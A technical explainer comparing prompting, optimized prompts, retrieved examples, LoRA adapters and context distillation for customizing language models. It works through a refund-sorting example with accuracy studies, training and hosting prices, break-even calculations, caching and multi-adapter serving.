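Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, using only a question based on the paper's label definitions. It did so on all eight test sets where the published method had not trained on the task's labels, but on only four of the other 38. It never matched the published method when there were more than 300 possible labels. These shares would probably be higher on a random sample of papers, because Šuppa and Kopčan deliberately included many hard ones.

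They then tested several methods on 13 configurations where Jev had scored below the published method, giving each the same 500 training labels and a validation set. The table shows how much of that gap each method closed.

| Method | Median share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Adjusting Jev's probabilities for each label | 23% |
| Optimizing the questions as well | 72% |
| Fine-tuning an encoder | 59% |
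| Training a LoRA adapter on Qwen3.8-27B | 97% |

LoRA beat the optimized questions by an average of 3.7 points. It was clearly ahead on six of the 13 configurations and clearly behind on none. Šuppa and Kopčan used eight of the configurations, including the test data, to develop their question optimizer, but it also closed 72% of the gap on the other five.

Jev and Qwen are different models, which could explain part of LoRA's lead. Šuppa and Kopčan partly checked this by giving Jev's optimized questions to Qwen3.8-27B without training it. That closed 65% of the gap from Qwen's own starting score. This suggests most of LoRA's lead came from training, although the questions were not written for Qwen and the two percentages have different starting points.

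The optimized questions also relied on a logistic regression, a small statistical model trained on the labels. Jev answered several questions about each text, and the regression turned the probabilities of the answers into a final label. Ordinary GEPA, which scores a prompt by the label the model picks, closed only 35–40% of the gap on the eight configurations where it was tested. The support company could use the same technique, because its server can read the probabilities that Llama assigns to the six refund labels.

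When Jev did worse than the published method, the most common cause was a labeling convention that wasn't clear from the label's name. In one hate-speech dataset, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups, but Jev interpreted the label literally. Stating such conventions in the question improved results by only 2.5 points, compared with 14.4 for the full set of optimized questions. Some of what can be learned from labeled examples is evidently hard to write down. The refund specification already states the company's main conventions, so an adapter should help less there than on a task with poorly documented labels.

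### Hundreds of examples in the prompt

Labeled examples can also go in the prompt. In 2024, longer context windows made it practical to include hundreds or thousands of them, and the paper *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* popularized the idea that year. This approach seemed especially promising for tasks with too few examples for fine-tuning.

Later work found that adding more examples to the prompt can lower accuracy. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), three examples in the prompt matched tuning on 5,000. Tuning kept improving with more data, while accuracy with examples in the prompt fell sharply beyond about 900. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 76% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, with 256 examples but 73% with 512, and ran out of memory with 1,024.

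Choosing relevant examples now looks more useful than adding as many as possible. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (Lu, Jhajj and colleagues, 2026) tested translation from English into ten languages that are rare in models' training data. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50 examples found by keyword search were about as good as 250 random ones, and 250 found by keyword search were about as good as 1,000 random ones.

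They also trained LoRA adapters for Gemma 3 27B on the same pool of 1,012 sentence pairs. The table shows how much the translations into Efik, a Nigerian language, overlap with reference translations.

| Gemma 3 27B | No examples | 5 retrieved | 25 retrieved | 250 retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19.8 | 25.5 | 28.4 | 29.3 |
| LoRA on 250 pairs | 24.1 | 26.3 | 28.2 | 29.4 |
| LoRA on 1,012 pairs | 27.3 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 30.1 |

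With 25 retrieved examples in the prompt, the model without fine-tuning beat the one with an adapter trained on all 1,012 pairs but no examples in the prompt. Using both worked best, though the adapter helped less as the number of examples grew. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, scored 33.5 with five examples, so the choice of model mattered more than either method.

With a similar amount of data, LoRA performed better in Šuppa and Kopčan's experiments and retrieval performed better here. The tasks probably explain the difference. Translating into Efik requires words that Gemma has barely learned, and a retrieved sentence can supply them during translation. Classification mostly requires drawing consistent boundaries between classes, which every labeled example helps to teach.

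### New facts, new formats and unfamiliar inputs

Models seem to use facts more flexibly when the facts are in the prompt than when the models learned them in training. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented facts that Gemini 1.5 Flash could not have already known. One dataset described fictional celebrities. After fine-tuning on sentences that gave a name and then a description, the model scored almost zero when it had to supply the name from the description. When the dataset was in its prompt instead, its score was nearly perfect.

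The advantage was smaller on some other datasets, and neither method did well when the model was given only a thing's category and had to infer the rest. Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by putting the training documents in a model's prompt, having it generate rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and adding these to the training data. A model fine-tuned on the expanded data often did better than one with the original documents in its prompt.

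Suppose the support company trained an adapter on the sentence "Sandals have a 14-day return limit". The model might answer questions about sandals correctly but fail to list sandals when a customer asks which products have a 14-day limit. Retrieving the policy avoids this problem and lets staff change the limit without retraining.

*LLM-as-Jev* (2026) goes too far in claiming that fine-tuning in general cannot add knowledge that pretraining left out, since Lampinen and colleagues' model learned new facts in the direction it was trained on. But small adapters trained on a few thousand examples are a poor way to teach a large body of facts.

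Fine-tuning is much better at teaching a format, at least to small models. *LLM-as-Jev* reports that it raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 22.2% to 60.5% on Banking77, a test of identifying the purpose of bank customers' messages. Models with 4 billion parameters gained little on a broad test because they already distinguished well between the possible answers, and their probabilities roughly matched how often they were right. In *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (2026), the models that gained most already followed the format well but still misjudged the content. One 3-billion-parameter model rose from 65.7% to 92.6% on 108 questions. The company should therefore look at the model's errors before training it. If they are mainly format errors, constrained decoding costs less than training an adapter, but repeated errors of judgment are a better reason to train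 one.

Narrow training can also teach shortcuts that fail on other inputs. Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, trained models to identify which of four mental-health forums a Reddit post came from. Of the posts from the anxiety forum, 69% contained "anxiety" or a related word. They tested most of the models again after deleting the names of the conditions from every post. These are the F1 scores for anxiety:

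| Model | Original posts | Condition names deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 0.846 | not tested |
| MentalBERT, a fine-tuned encoder | 0.831 | 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5-3B with LoRA | 0.812 | 0.559 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, prompted | 0.806 | 0.720 |

On the original posts, the adapter beat one frontier model and lost to another. Its score fell the most when the obvious words were removed. Huynh and Pham suggest that training taught the model to rely on those words, although the models also differ in size and design. The comparison was unfair to GPT-5.6 Luna because 15% of its answers matched none of the four labels and were counted as wrong. Restricting its output to those labels would probably have raised its score.

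In another example, from *LLM-as-Jev*, a model trained only to identify users' intentions began answering "yes" too often, and its accuracy on a broader test fell from 81.4% to 74.9%. That drop matters little for an adapter that only sorts refund messages, but it would matter if the company also used the adapter for related tasks.

### Behavior that prompts can and cannot reach

Dingler draws on earlier work in control theory to distinguish the approaches in general terms. Prompting can only produce behaviors already in a fixed model's "reachable set", while fine-tuning changes which behaviors are in that set.

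For a single message, the idea is almost trivial. A prompt that orders the model to reply "duplicate charge" makes that answer reachable, but it is useless for sorting. The company needs one prompt that gives the right label for every message. Let f(w, u, x) be the answer of a model with weights w to message x under prompt u. Each prompt then defines a rule for turning messages into labels, and the reachable set for prompts of up to k tokens is

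{ f(w, u, ·) : u has at most k tokens }

Training replaces w with new weights, which produces a different set of rules. It may add useful rules and remove others, so "enlarges" is not quite the right word.

Weights can represent far more rules than a prompt can. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token in a prompt can carry at most 17 bits, and a 2,000-token prompt at most 34,000. A rank-16 adapter takes up 84 MB, or about 670 million bits. But the labels on 1,000 refund messages contain only 2,600 bits, which would fit easily in either. In practice, the success of prompting depends on whether some prompt makes this particular model apply the right rule, and whether anyone can find that prompt.

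*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) describes an adapter with only 65,537 parameters, placed at one layer of Qwen3-8B. On questions that required the model to combine two to five fictional facts, the adapter raised accuracy from 41.2% to 97.4% with the same prompts. On questions with six facts, which were longer than any in training, accuracy rose from 23% to 88%. It is hard to show that no prompt could produce the same gains without the adapter.

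The adapter clearly achieved something that those prompts did not. But the original model already answered 81% of the two-fact questions, and the adapter's success with six facts suggests that it extended a procedure the model partly had. A different prompt, perhaps one that asked the model to write down each step, might have produced some of the same gain. Petrov and colleagues' experiments on small transformers are still clearer evidence of a real limit, because a prefix failed completely on a task that an adapter of the same size could learn.

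Training can also change how much a model learns from its prompt. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) compares a Qwen model before and after further pretraining on prompts full of tabular examples. On one dataset, the original model scored about 60% whether the prompt contained 8 examples or 512. After the extra training, it scored 56% with 8 examples and 84% with 512. A random forest, a standard method for tabular data, scored 91%.

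Dingler's distinction is sound, but a team can rarely use it to choose an approach in advance. The team can't list everything a model could do under every possible prompt, so it has to make a serious attempt at prompting and see what errors remain.

### Optimizing the prompt and the weights together

A fine-tuned model still needs a prompt, so the company can combine the two methods. *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (2024) proposed BetterTogether, which optimizes the prompt, fine-tunes the model on successful outputs produced with that prompt, and then optimizes the prompt again for the new weights. Optimizing the prompt first gives the model more successful outputs to learn from, and the last step corrects any mismatch between the old prompt and the tuned model. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025) extends the combination to reinforcement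 learning.

*VeriInteresting* (2026), a study of models that write code for designing computer chips, found that the best prompts for a base model often harmed its fine-tuned version. This is probably because the fine-tuned models had learned to write code directly, so prompts that asked for intermediate steps didn't match their training. Optimized prompts narrowed the performance gap between the base and fine-tuned models but didn't always close it.

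The wording of the prompt during training also affects performance. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) describes a program that rephrases the prompt before each stage of training and chooses the version on which the current model has the lowest loss. This improved Qwen3-8B's average performance over a sequence of tasks by 0.55 to 1.89 points. Choosing the version with the highest loss made performance worse.

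If the company wants to retrieve examples at run time, it can also include examples in the training prompts. *Contrast Matters* (2026) tested this on translation and on turning questions into database queries or other formal code. When the training prompts contained random examples, the model learned to mostly ignore relevant ones. When they contained only very similar examples, it tended to copy their answers and did worse on inputs with no close match. Mixing random and similar examples avoided both problems.

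### Distilling a prompt into the weights

The company could also train an adapter to imitate its 2,000-token prompt, a technique called context distillation. A teacher model receives the prompt and a message, and a student model that receives only the message learns to give the same answer. The training requires real messages but no labels.

In older versions, the teacher writes the answers and the student learns to reproduce them. The student then practices only on the teacher's text, although in use it must continue from its own, including its mistakes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, therefore have the student write the answer. For a message x, an answer y and a prompt c, their loss is the average over the answer's tokens of

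Σ p_S(v | x, earlier tokens) log [p_S(v | x, earlier tokens) / p_T(v | c, x, earlier tokens)]

where p_S and p_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token v. Their program sums over only the student's most probable tokens to save computation.

Suppose each refund label is one token. The teacher gives "duplicate charge" a probability of 0.9 and "other" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The loss is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.04. The loss is largest when the student gives a high probability to an answer to which the teacher gives a low one.

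Ye and colleagues tried this with prompts that another program had already optimized. With Llama 3.1 8B, they measured accuracy on about 500 test items for each task:

| Method | Medical questions | Classifying harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 68.4 | 70.7 |
| Optimized prompt | 72.2 | 75.3 |
| Older distillation, no prompt at run time | 75.2 | 77.2 |
| On-policy distillation, no prompt at run time | 76.7 | 79.6 |

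Training took 50 steps with 128 messages each. The gaps between the two kinds of distillation are within the margin of error for 500 items, but the on-policy version also scored higher in three of four comparisons on two other models. More surprisingly, the students scored higher than the prompt they were trained to imitate, even though their training included no correct answers. Training may have made their answers more consistent, but the results don't establish why they did better.

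After distillation, the company should remove the old prompt. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that restoring the prompt reduced accuracy in eight of 14 set-ups and often overturned answers the student had got right without it. The distillation loss trains the student only on inputs without the prompt, so it doesn't constrain the student's answers when the prompt is present. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for any difference between the student's answers with and without the prompt, which reduced the share of correct answers that the prompt overturned by an average of 7.2 percentage points.

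The parts of a prompt that change often should stay in the prompt. The company could distill the six label definitions and the rule about two complaints into the model, but keep supplying the current returns policy at run time. Celikik and colleagues did something similar. They trained on examples and shortened their prompt from 3,810 tokens to 375, keeping the concept names, the output format and a few brief rules.

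### A fair test for refund sorting

To run its own comparison, the company should let both approaches use all 1,200 messages it has labeled for development. Staff could optimize the prompt on these messages and retrieve similar ones as examples, then train adapters with the three learning rates suggested earlier. Both approaches would have the same limit on output labels and the same number of attempts. The company should test the final versions on 400 messages not used in development.

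Suppose the prompt gets 384 of 400 messages right and the adapter 392 (invented scores again). The most useful information is how often the methods disagree, which can't be read from their scores of 96% and 98%. If the adapter alone is right on 14 messages and the prompt alone on six, two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. If the test had 800 messages and the split was 28 to 12, that would fall to about 2%.

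Staff should also test both approaches on messages from a shop that contributed no training data, and on complaints reworded to avoid obvious terms such as "refund" and "charged twice". If the adapter scores higher than the alternative on the ordinary test but lower on these, it has probably learned the vocabulary of a few shops, and the company would do better to collect more varied messages before deploying it.

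## What one customized task costs to build and run

In that invented test, the adapter labeled eight more of the 400 messages correctly than the prompt did. If both are accurate enough for the company, cost may decide between them. An adapter costs more to build than a prompt, but it removes 2,000 tokens from every request. Whether it saves money overall depends mostly on how many requests the task receives.

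The table lists the costs for refund sorting, assuming that a typical message has 100 tokens.

| Cost | Text prompt | LoRA adapter | When the company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 400 labeled messages | The same 400 | Once per task |
| Labels for building | 200 messages | 1,200 messages | Once per task |
| Building | Revisions by staff, or an automated search | Training runs | Once per base version |
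| Evaluation | 840,000 tokens per full test | 40,000 tokens per full test | Once per base version, for each candidate |
| Release | Staff time to check and install a text file | The same for an adapter file | Once per base version |
| Input | 2,000 prompt tokens and the message | The message | Every request |
| Hosting | Nothing beyond the base model | Sometimes a surcharge or a dedicated server | Every request or every hour |
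| Latency | Time to read the prompt | A slight delay from the extra arithmetic | Every request |

A vector prompt takes about as much to build as an adapter, since it needs the same labels and a training run, but it adds 32 positions to each request. A steering vector needs examples and some trials to choose the layer and strength, and it adds no tokens.

### Services that still sell training

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning, but several other companies still sell training, usually by the token. Together AI's *Fine-Tuning Pricing* gives a typical formula:

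billed tokens = passes × training tokens + evaluations × validation tokens

For 1,000 training messages and 200 validation messages, three passes and three evaluations come to 360,000 tokens.

The prices below come from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*, and the price list of Fireworks AI, which hosts open models. Together's training rate comes instead from another vendor's summary, Morph's *Together AI Pricing* (2026).

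| Service and date of prices (2026) | Training, per million tokens | Running the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Tinker, November 13 | $0.44 for Qwen3-8B, $4.10 for Qwen3.8-27B | Customer downloads the adapter; hosted serving is in beta for three models |
| Fireworks, November 23 | $2.14 for Qwen 3.6 35B A3B, $4.10 for Qwen 3.8 27B | Shared servers, or a dedicated H100 GPU at $8.00 an hour |
| Google, August 28 | $0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B, $10 for Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.5 times the base price for Gemini 3 and later |
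| Amazon, August 17 | $80 an hour for reinforcement fine-tuning of Qwen3 32B | $0.20 for input and $0.78 for output per million tokens (Qwen3 32B) |
| Together, July | $0.48 for models of up to 16 billion parameters | Dedicated server, billed by the minute |

Thinking Machines retired Llama 3.1 8B in June 2026, so the support company would have to train its adapter elsewhere. It could rent the training from Together, download the adapter and load it into vLLM on a local cluster, as Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) describes, and pay Together no hosting fee. It could also train on its own GPUs. Huynh (2026) estimated in *Tinker Model Pricing* that, for small models, Tinker costs two to four times as much as the raw computing, but on a job this small the difference is less than a dollar.

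### The up-front cost of an adapter

Training the refund-sorting adapter at three learning rates takes about 900,000 tokens. That would cost $0.60 at Google's price for Llama 3.1 8B and $9 at its price for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Together AI would charge $12 for the three runs, because most of its jobs have a $4 minimum. Leaving packing on, which combines short examples into one sequence, also saves money there. With packing off, Together bills every example at the maximum sequence length, so a 100-token message would cost about 40 times as much with a 4,096-token limit.

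People's time costs much more. If someone earning $40 an hour labels a message every 30 seconds, 1,000 labels cost about $330. Two hours of an engineer's time at $80 an hour add $160, which brings the total to roughly $500, with training making up less than 3% of it. (The wages and hours are invented, and a team's first adapter would surely take longer than two hours.)

The comparison should include only what the adapter costs beyond the prompt, so it leaves out the test set, which both need. If the company would label the extra 1,000 messages anyway to improve its prompt, the adapter's additional cost falls to about $170. Distilling the existing prompt into an adapter would also add about $170, since it needs no labels.

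Tasks that produce written replies cost more to evaluate, because people have to read the replies. AWS charges $0.21 for each completed rating in its evaluation tool, even when customers supply their own raters. A round of 400 replies would cost $84 plus the raters' wages.

### The cost of searching for a prompt

Comparisons often treat a prompt as free, but an automated search also uses a lot of tokens. AWS publishes formulas for its Advanced Prompt Optimizer. With N examples, a prompt of P tokens and answers of O tokens, the model under test processes

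16 × N × (P + O)

tokens. For 200 development messages, a 2,000-token prompt and a 5-token label, that is 6.4 million tokens, or $4.80 at $0.75 per million. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewrites the prompts and reads 101 × (3,700 + 0.35P) tokens, which costs about $1.30. AWS does not estimate how much Sonnet writes, but if each of 101 calls produced a new 2,000-token prompt, that would add $3. The whole search would then cost about $9, similar to training an adapter. If Sonnet also had to grade the answers, it would add at least $19. Refund sorting avoids that expense because a program can compare labels.

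The cost also depends on how many candidate prompts the optimizer tests. CRAFT, which looks for short, accurate prompts, can produce 48 new ones a round, or 384 in eight rounds. Scoring all of them on 200 messages would take 76,800 runs. Kumar and colleagues instead divide the validation set into groups and test only eight prompts on one group in each round. With four groups of 50 messages, eight rounds take 3,200 runs.

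Agents are far more expensive to optimize. GEPA used an average of 3,936 runs per task in its original experiments. An agent that processed 50,000 tokens per run would use 197 million tokens over that many runs. This would cost about $150 at $0.75 per million tokens, or $980 at $5 per million, the price Google Cloud lists for Claude Opus 5.

### The break-even point

An adapter pays for itself after this many requests:

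requests needed = F / (s − e)

F is the additional one-time cost. The saving s is the number of prompt tokens removed from each request multiplied by the price per token, and e is any extra charge per request for running the tuned model. If e is at least as large as s, the adapter never pays for itself.

This example assumes that F = $500, that each request uses 2,000 fewer tokens, and that there is no extra charge. At $0.75 per million tokens, each request saves $0.0015, so it takes about 333,000 requests to break even. If the provider already charges only a tenth of that price for cached tokens, the saving is $0.00015 per request and it takes about 3.3 million requests. The table shows how strongly the break-even point depends on the price.

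| Price per million prompt tokens | Example | Requests needed to recover $500 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | Gemini 3.7 Flash from January 2027 | 167,000 |
| $0.75 | Gemini 3.7 Flash until then | 333,000 |
| $0.15 | Ministral 8B on AWS | 1.7 million |
| $0.075 | Gemini 3.7 Flash until January 2027, cached | 3.3 million |
| $0.006 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Fireworks, cached | 42 million |

Google Cloud describes $0.75 as an introductory price, so a company that calculated its savings in December 2026 would be badly out by January.

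The company replaces its base model every six months, so an adapter has to recover its cost within that time. That takes about 1,800 requests a day at $0.75 per million tokens, or about 18,000 at the cached price. The labels can be reused with the next base model. If a new adapter then costs $170, it needs about 620 and 6,200 requests a day, respectively.

Shortening the prompt captures some of the savings that training would provide. Suppose a $20 search cuts the prompt to 1,000 tokens without losing accuracy. At the uncached price, the search pays for itself in 27,000 requests. It also doubles the number of requests an adapter would need to break even, because only half the tokens remain to be removed.

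### What prompt caching saves

Prompt caching works because a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two requests begin with the same 2,000 tokens, the server can compute that part of the KV cache once and use it for both. If an early token changes, the server has to recompute the cache from that token on. The company should therefore put its fixed instructions first, followed by any retrieved passages and then the customer's message.

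For Llama 3.1 8B, caching the keys and values of a 2,000-token prompt takes about 262 MB of memory. Providers price caching differently. Fireworks charges nothing to create a cache and takes 50% off cached input by default, with much larger discounts for some models. Google Cloud lists cached input at a tenth of the normal price for several Anthropic models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Creating the cache costs 1.25 times the normal price if it lasts five minutes and twice the normal price if it lasts an hour. The five-minute cache saves money once two requests use it, and the one-hour cache once three do.

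Google charges $1 per million tokens per hour to store a prompt for Gemini 3.6 Flash, or $0.002 an hour for a 2,000-token prompt. Each request that reuses the stored prompt saves $0.00135, so two requests an hour cover the fee.

If a task gets little traffic, its cache will often expire between requests. If 90% of requests find the prompt in the cache and the rest cost the full $0.75 per million tokens, the average price is $0.1425 per million tokens, and the $500 adapter breaks even at about 1.75 million requests. Fireworks reports hit rates of up to 99.6% for long agent runs, where each step repeats the text of the previous ones. Separate customer messages share only the fixed prompt, so the company should measure its own hit rate.

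### Extra charges for a tuned model

Google's surcharge makes little difference when prompts are uncached and outputs are short. At the introductory prices for Gemini Flash, a 100-token message and a 5-token label cost about $0.000094, so charging 1.5 times as much adds $0.000047. Break-even rises from 333,000 requests to 344,000 with an uncached prompt, and from 3.3 million to 4.8 million with a cached one.

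The surcharge matters much more for written replies. At $3.75 per million output tokens, a 100-token message and its 150-token reply normally cost $0.00064. The surcharge adds $0.00032, while removing a cached prompt saves only $0.00015, so the tuned model would cost more at any request volume.

With a dedicated server, the company pays for time instead of tokens. At Fireworks' price of $8.00 an hour, running an H100 continuously for six months costs $35,040. Each request to the tuned model then saves the full token price of the alternative, and these savings must cover both the server and the initial $500. For refund sorting, this requires 22 million requests in six months, or about 122,000 a day, if the alternative's prompt is uncached, and 146 million, or 800,000 a day, if it is cached.

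Few support tasks are that busy on their own. A company can reduce the bill by sharing the server among many adapters or shutting it down when it is idle. Fireworks stops idle servers after an hour by default. AWS bills imported models in five-minute windows and stops them after five minutes without a request. An imported Llama 3.1 8B needs two units at $0.05718 a minute each, so a single request in a quiet period costs 57 cents.

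Hosting prices can also rise during an adapter's life. Morph's *Fireworks AI Pricing* (2026) listed the same H100 at $7.00 an hour in July, and Fireworks listed it at $8.00 four months later.

The support company avoids these charges because it already runs its own server, but it also saves less by removing the prompt. Reading 2,000 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 32 trillion arithmetic operations, or roughly a tenth of a second on an H100. At $8.00 an hour, that time costs about $0.00022, so the adapter would need about 2.3 million requests to recover $500. The adapter would need many more if vLLM already reuses the cached prompt. The company saves money only if it can rent fewer GPUs or use the freed time for other work. Otherwise, the main benefit is that uncached requests finish a tenth of a second sooner.

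### Small tuned models and large prompted ones

The savings can be much larger when a tuned model replaces a bigger one. Sorting refunds with Claude Sonnet 5 and a cached 2,000-token prompt costs about $0.00065 per request at Google Cloud's August 2026 prices. An 8-billion-parameter model that needs no long prompt would cost about $0.000016 per request, based on AWS's price for Ministral 8B. The small model is about 40 times cheaper, and the savings cover the $500 adapter after roughly 790,000 requests.

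Part of the difference comes from the shorter input, and the rest from the price per token, which is higher for large models partly because they do more arithmetic. A general model needs its size to handle law, programming and many languages, but sorting messages into six categories uses very little of that capacity.

Even smaller models can be suitable if the task only requires a label. Valdes Gonzalez found that fine-tuned encoders cost 10 to 100 times less than prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reduced latency by a similar factor. An encoder produces its label in one step, whereas a language model generates even a short label token by token. But Valdes Gonzalez measured the encoders under sustained use, and each request would cost more on a server that sat idle for most of the day.

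The advantage tends to shrink as general models become cheaper. In an extreme case from AWS's price list, Llama 2 Chat 13B costs $0.75 per million input tokens, while the newer, similarly sized Gemma 3 12B costs $0.09. Removing 2,000 tokens from each request recovers $500 after 333,000 requests at the older model's price, but only after 2.8 million at the newer one's. Newer models are not always cheaper, though. Google charges $0.30 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, $0.50 for Gemini 3 Flash and $1.50 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. To benefit from falling prices, a customer has to check whether a cheaper model can now do the same task.

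Suppose refund sorting receives 200,000 requests a month, and the company trains its adapter to avoid paying for Sonnet 5. After two months, the adapter has saved about $254. The company then finds that GLM 5.3 Flash, which costs about $0.00008 per request on Fireworks with a cached prompt, also passes the test. Compared with GLM 5.3 Flash, the adapter saves only about $0.00006 per request. Recovering the remaining $246 of the adapter's cost would take another 20 months, but the company will replace the adapter's base model in four months. It would be safer to train an adapter only if it can recover its cost within two or three months.

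## How cost and quality change as the number of tasks grows

The break-even calculations for a single task leave out costs that appear only when a company has many tasks. Some of these costs depend on whether the company uses prompts or adapters, while others grow at the same rate under every approach.

### Memory for 1, 50 and 500 tasks

The table shows how much storage each approach needs in the running example. Every approach except merged copies also needs one 16 GB base model. The last column gives the GPU memory needed to keep all 500 tasks ready for immediate use.

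| Customization | Storage, 1 task | Storage, 50 tasks | Storage, 500 tasks | GPU memory, 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged copies | 16 GB | 800 GB | 8 TB | 8 TB |
| LoRA adapters | 84 MB | 4.2 GB | 42 GB | 42 GB |
| Vector prompts | 262 KB | 13 MB | 131 MB | 2.1 GB |
| Text prompts | 8 KB | 400 KB | 4 MB | 131 GB |

Text prompts need the least disk space, but long ones need more GPU memory than adapters because of the KV cache. For each token, every one of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each. At 2 bytes per number, that makes 128 KiB per token, so an 8 KB text file takes up 262 MB in the cache. The company's adapter takes up as much memory as 640 cached tokens, so any prompt longer than that needs more GPU memory than the adapter.

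An H100 has 80 GB of memory, of which 64 GB is free once the base model is loaded. Fifty cached prompts or 50 adapters fit easily. Five hundred adapters also fit but leave only about 22 GB for live requests, and 500 cached prompts don't fit. The company doesn't need every task on the GPU at once, because the server can discard an idle prompt's cache and recompute it in about a tenth of a second when it's needed again, or move idle adapters to main memory.

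The example adapter is a typical size. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, examined 7,051 public adapters for seven base models. Their median rank was 16, and three quarters covered all seven matrices in each layer. The median file for an 8-billion-parameter model was 160 MiB, twice the size of the example adapter's file, because people usually save adapters as 32-bit numbers.

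### How one server runs many adapters

At each step, a model generates one token per request, and the GPU has to read all 16 GB of weights from memory. Servers therefore batch requests, so that one read produces a token for each of perhaps 100 requests. Merged copies lose much of this benefit because requests for different tasks need different weights. Each of fifty lightly used merged models might need a 16 GB read to serve one or two requests.

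Separate adapters let all the tasks share the base model's computation. At each adapted matrix, the server does the following:

1. It multiplies the activations of every request in the batch by the shared matrix W.
2. It groups the requests by task and multiplies each group by that task's A, which reduces each activation from 4,096 numbers to 16.
3. It multiplies the results by the task's B, which expands them to the size of W's output.
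4. It adds them to the results of the first step.

GPUs are inefficient at the many small, irregular operations in the adapter steps. Two research systems from late 2023, Punica and S-LoRA, addressed this problem. Punica's kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) finds the right adapter for each request within a batch, and S-LoRA's kernels also handle adapters of different ranks. S-LoRA keeps every adapter in main memory and copies the active ones into a pool of GPU memory shared with the KV cache, so the same space can hold adapters or long conversations, depending on demand. S-LoRA's developers tested it with up to 2,000 adapters.

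Popular serving programs have since adopted these ideas. vLLM can load an adapter without restarting, and it removes the least recently used one when space runs out. The operator limits how many adapters can be on the GPU at once, and requests for further adapters have to wait. However, llama.cpp, which many people use on small machines, does not batch requests that use different adapters.

Adapters make it harder to reuse cached computation across tasks. Kliukovkin points out that keys and values computed with one adapter are generally wrong for another. If separate adapters sort a long customer conversation, summarize it and draft a reply, the server has to process the conversation three times. With text prompts, it could process the conversation only once by putting it before the instructions. Some newer adapter designs can reuse the base model's cache, but most of them require special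 training.

### Throughput, delay and loading time

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRazor*, measured how much vLLM 0.30, released in September 2026, slows down when a batch uses many adapters. They ran batches of 256 requests on an H100 and increased the number of different adapters from 8 to 128. The median time per step rose from 22 to 49 milliseconds with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 36 to 80 milliseconds with Mistral 7B. At the Mistral speeds, a 150-token reply would take 5.4 seconds with 8 adapters in the batch and 12 seconds with 128. A five-token refund label would take 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, respectively.

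Much of the delay comes from how vLLM divides the work. The GPU processes requests in blocks of, for example, 16. For each adapter, vLLM reserves 16 blocks, enough for the whole batch of 256 requests. With 128 adapters, each adapter has only two requests on average, so one block would usually be enough. The other 15 have no requests to process, but starting and checking them still takes time. Li and colleagues matched the number of blocks more closely to the actual requests and tuned the block sizes. This raised throughput 2.3 times on the Llama model and 2.4 times on Mistral, without skipping any of the adapters' computation.

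Dropping a request's adapter partway through an answer and letting the base model finish increased speed further. Together, the two changes tripled Mistral's throughput, but average accuracy across both models fell by 1.8 percentage points. The speedup would not be worth that loss for a task that barely passes its test.

The 128 adapters were copies of only four trained ones. This should not affect the speed measurements, because each copy had its own memory and the server treated it as a different adapter. Even without the improvements, vLLM on one GPU served about 25 requests a second on Mistral, or 2.2 million a day, with answers averaging 65 tokens. Many companies would therefore not notice the slowdown.

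Compression can help with larger collections. Brüel Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Compress then Serve*, trained rank-16 adapters for 1,000 tasks on a Mistral 7B model and approximated each one as

BᵢAᵢ ≈ UΣᵢVᵀ

The adapters in a group share the large matrices U and V, and each task has only its own small matrix Σᵢ. If Σᵢ is 64 by 64, it has 4,096 numbers, compared with 131,072 for a rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. With more than 1,000 adapters, compression increased throughput by a factor of 1.6, to 80% of the speed of a single merged model. The uncompressed adapters must therefore have run at about half the merged model's speed.

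The approximation loses information unless U and V are large enough to cover every direction the adapters use. Unrelated tasks tend to use different directions, so Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues grouped similar adapters together. In their tests, approximation errors of around 60% did not reduce performance. The company would still have to retest every task after compression, because average performance can stay high even when one adapter is badly damaged.

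Loading times are harder to find. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) reports that 27,415 loading operations at a commercial image-generation service took an average of 4.4 seconds each, with 1% taking more than 8.2 seconds. The service runs a different kind of model, so these figures may not carry over to language models. Copying an 84 MB adapter from main memory at 50 GB a second should take about 2 milliseconds, whereas reading it from a drive at 500 MB a second should take about 170 milliseconds. The company should therefore keep all its adapters in main memory, where 500 of them need only 42 GB.

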